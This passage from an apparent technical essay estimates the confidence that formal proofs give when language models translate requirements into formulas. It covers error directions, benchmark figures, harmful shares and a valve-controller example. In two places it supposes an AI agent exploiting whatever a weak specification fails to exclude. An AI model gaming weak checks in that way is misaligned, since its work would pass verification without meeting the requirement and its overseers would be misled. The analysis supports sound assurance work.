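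The doubts are 52%, 19% and 44%. They add up to 115%, so the sum of doubts gives a confidence of 0. Multiplying the confidences gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or about 22%. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that 22% is exact in this case because each figure is conditional on the step before. For example, the 56% is the chance of timely removal once the safety claim has become false. Multiplying the figures therefore doesn't require assuming independence.

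The 0 is a lower limit. If nobody knows how the subclaims are related, these figures can't guarantee any confidence, but the true figure could be as high as 48%, the confidence in the weakest subclaim. The limit from summing the doubts holds however they are related, and it is exact when no two subclaims can be false together. The original paper is mistaken in saying that the sum also assumes independence.

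### Mistakes that do no harm

All of these figures concern whether the formulas are right. The operator cares whether the system does what its authors wanted, and some wrong formulas don't put that at risk.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the possible errors with a program that searches a sorted list for a number. The program should return the first position where the number occurs, or −1 if it is absent. The specification has an assumption about the input and a guarantee about the output, and either can be too weak or too strong.

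| Mistake | Example | What a successful proof is then worth |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee too weak | Accepts any position where the number occurs | The program may return the wrong position |
| Guarantee too strong | Demands a position even when the number is absent | Any program that passed would be right, but none can pass |
| Assumption too weak | Allows unsorted lists | The program works on sorted lists too |
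| Assumption too strong | Excludes lists with repeated numbers | The program may fail on those lists |

Proving a guarantee that is stronger than intended also proves the intended one. For assumptions, the safe error is to be too weak, because a proof covers only the situations its assumptions allow. An assumption that allows too much makes the proof harder but leaves out no real situation.

Too-strong guarantees can still cause trouble indirectly. The U formula for the valve becomes harmful if engineers prove it by assuming a reset within an hour. Too-strong guarantees may also make the system less useful. A valve that never reopens after an alarm, even after a reset, satisfies the original safety requirement but stops the plant from running.

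### Which direction translators err in

A formula can also be neither weaker nor stronger than the intended one, for example when it drops one condition and adds another. Proving such a formula doesn't prove the intended one either, so we have no reason to expect half of the mistakes to be harmless.

Wu, George and Anandkumar (2026), in *ITPEval*, come closest to measuring this directly. They had language models translate theorem statements between proof languages, then checked by computer whether each of 322 translations into Lean implied the reference statement and vice versa. Both directions held for 174. The translation was provably weaker in 16 cases and provably stronger in none. The check established neither direction for the remaining 132, some of which may be correct translations that its limited proof search couldn't verify. The models translated from one formal language to another,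 so they may make different errors when translating from English.

The evidence on temporal logic is more mixed. Besides the 23 formulas that could be true when the system broke the requirement, Newcomb and Ochoa counted seven that imposed something not in the requirement and 32 that left out part of it. Leaving a condition out of the "if" part of a formula strengthens it, because the formula then applies more often, but leaving out part of the consequence weakens it.

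*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports on a small specialized model that got 72% of its translations wrong. Of the wrong outputs, 12.3% were formulas so strong that no run could satisfy them, and 7.4% were so weak that every run did. Software can detect both kinds. But 71.6% were plausible formulas with the wrong meaning. In a sample of 100 of these, 41 had operators with the wrong scope and 28 had the wrong temporal operator, often W where U belonged. Using W for U is the opposite of the valve mistake and makes a guarantee too weak.

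The paper's example of a scope error is harmless. The model wrote (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r). If the first formula is true, then either r is true now or q is false now. In both cases q → r is true now, so the second formula is true. The written formula is therefore stronger than the intended one, and a proof of it would also prove the intended one. Knowing the type of mistake isn't enough to tell whether it makes the formula stronger or weaker.

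Weak specifications are common among program contracts, where models usually see the code. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) found that 22.7% of 14,936 verified specifications did not constrain the result. One of its examples, for a program that should swap upper and lower case and leave other characters alone, is wrong in both harmful directions. The specification excludes valid inputs such as "+", and requires only that a lowercase letter produce some capital letter, so a program that always returned "A" would pass. In *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), 62.9% of the output conditions that Claude 4.5 wrote at the first attempt were correct, meaning they allowed the right behaviour, but only 20.7% were complete, meaning they also ruled out wrong behaviour.

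The direction of the error can even change between attempts. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) gives an example in which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a weak condition, a strong one and a correct one for the same method, and the code verified against all three.

### How large the harmful share is

An assessor needs a number for the *harmful share*, the proportion of misstated formulas for which the verified system breaks the requirement. Even a formula that is too weak may do no harm, as with the latching valve controller.

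Rushby gives a reason to think the share is below 1. A flaw in a specification puts a theorem in doubt only if the proof uses the flaw, and even then the theorem may be true. The flaws others found in his own specifications, mentioned earlier, never invalidated his theorems.

This supports a factor below 1 but gives little indication of its size. Rushby doesn't give the number of flaws. Even if there were ten, all harmless, the 95% upper confidence bound on the harmful share would be about 26%, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 5%. His point also applies best to background definitions, which a proof may never use in a way that matters. The valve formula is what engineers prove, so a flaw in it always changes the theorem. Rushby also knew what his theorems were meant to establish, whereas an AI agent may exploit whatever a weak formula fails to exclude.

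In the study of C programs by Wang and colleagues, about a third of the specifications that the researchers could classify as unfaithful let a faulty program pass. The share was 17% for GPT-5.5 (33 of 189), 39% for DeepSeek-v4-pro (69 of 178) and 45% for GPT-5.4-mini (83 of 186). These figures are a rough guide, because they are too high for systems that are mostly sound to begin with and may be too low where engineers keep repairing a system until it passes. In *SWE-Proof*, auditors rejected the specifications of some repairs, and 22% of those repairs failed hidden tests, which is within the same range.

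### The valve system from start to finish

Suppose that everything except the 40 formulas is sound, that 2% of formulas are still wrong after the engineers' checks and a successful proof, and that 30% of those wrong formulas are harmful. Each formula then has a 2% × 30% = 0.6% chance of a harmful error. An operator who relies only on the valve formula can be 99.4% confident in its guarantee. If the errors are independent, confidence that the system meets all 40 requirements is 0.994⁴⁰, or about 79%.

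The next table changes one input at a time. An error rate of 0.1% is about what remained after using claimcheck in the earlier example with manufactured mistakes, and 10% is slightly below the rate at which Ma and colleagues' system mistranslated aerospace requirements.

| Input | Favourable value | Confidence | Unfavourable value | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate per formula | 0.1% | 99% | 10% | 30% |
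| Dependence between errors | Always together | 98% | Never together | 76% |
| Harmful share | 17% | 87% | 45% | 70% |

If errors always occur together and each wrong formula independently has a 30% chance of being harmful, confidence is 98%, not 99.4%, because a mistake that makes 40 formulas wrong will almost certainly be harmful in at least one.

The error rate affects the result most because the evidence leaves it uncertain by a factor of 100, while the measured shares of wrong formulas that do harm differ by less than a factor of three. If errors are independent, only the product of the error rate and the harmful share matters, so halving either has the same effect. The harmful share could matter more if an AI agent exploits weak formulas. If every wrong formula did harm, confidence would fall from 79% to 45%.

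If errors are independent, confidence in the guarantee is 16% with the worst values of the error rate and harmful share, and 99% with the best. That range is too wide to support a decision about the plant. Engineers could narrow it by grading about 1,000 formulas of the same kind that had passed the same checks and proofs. If 20 were wrong, the error rate would probably be between 1% and 3%, and confidence in the guarantee would be between 58% and 93%.

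They could also reduce the number of formulas that have to be right. If only five of the 40 protect people from a gas leak, confidence that all five are right is about 97% at the original 2% and 30%.
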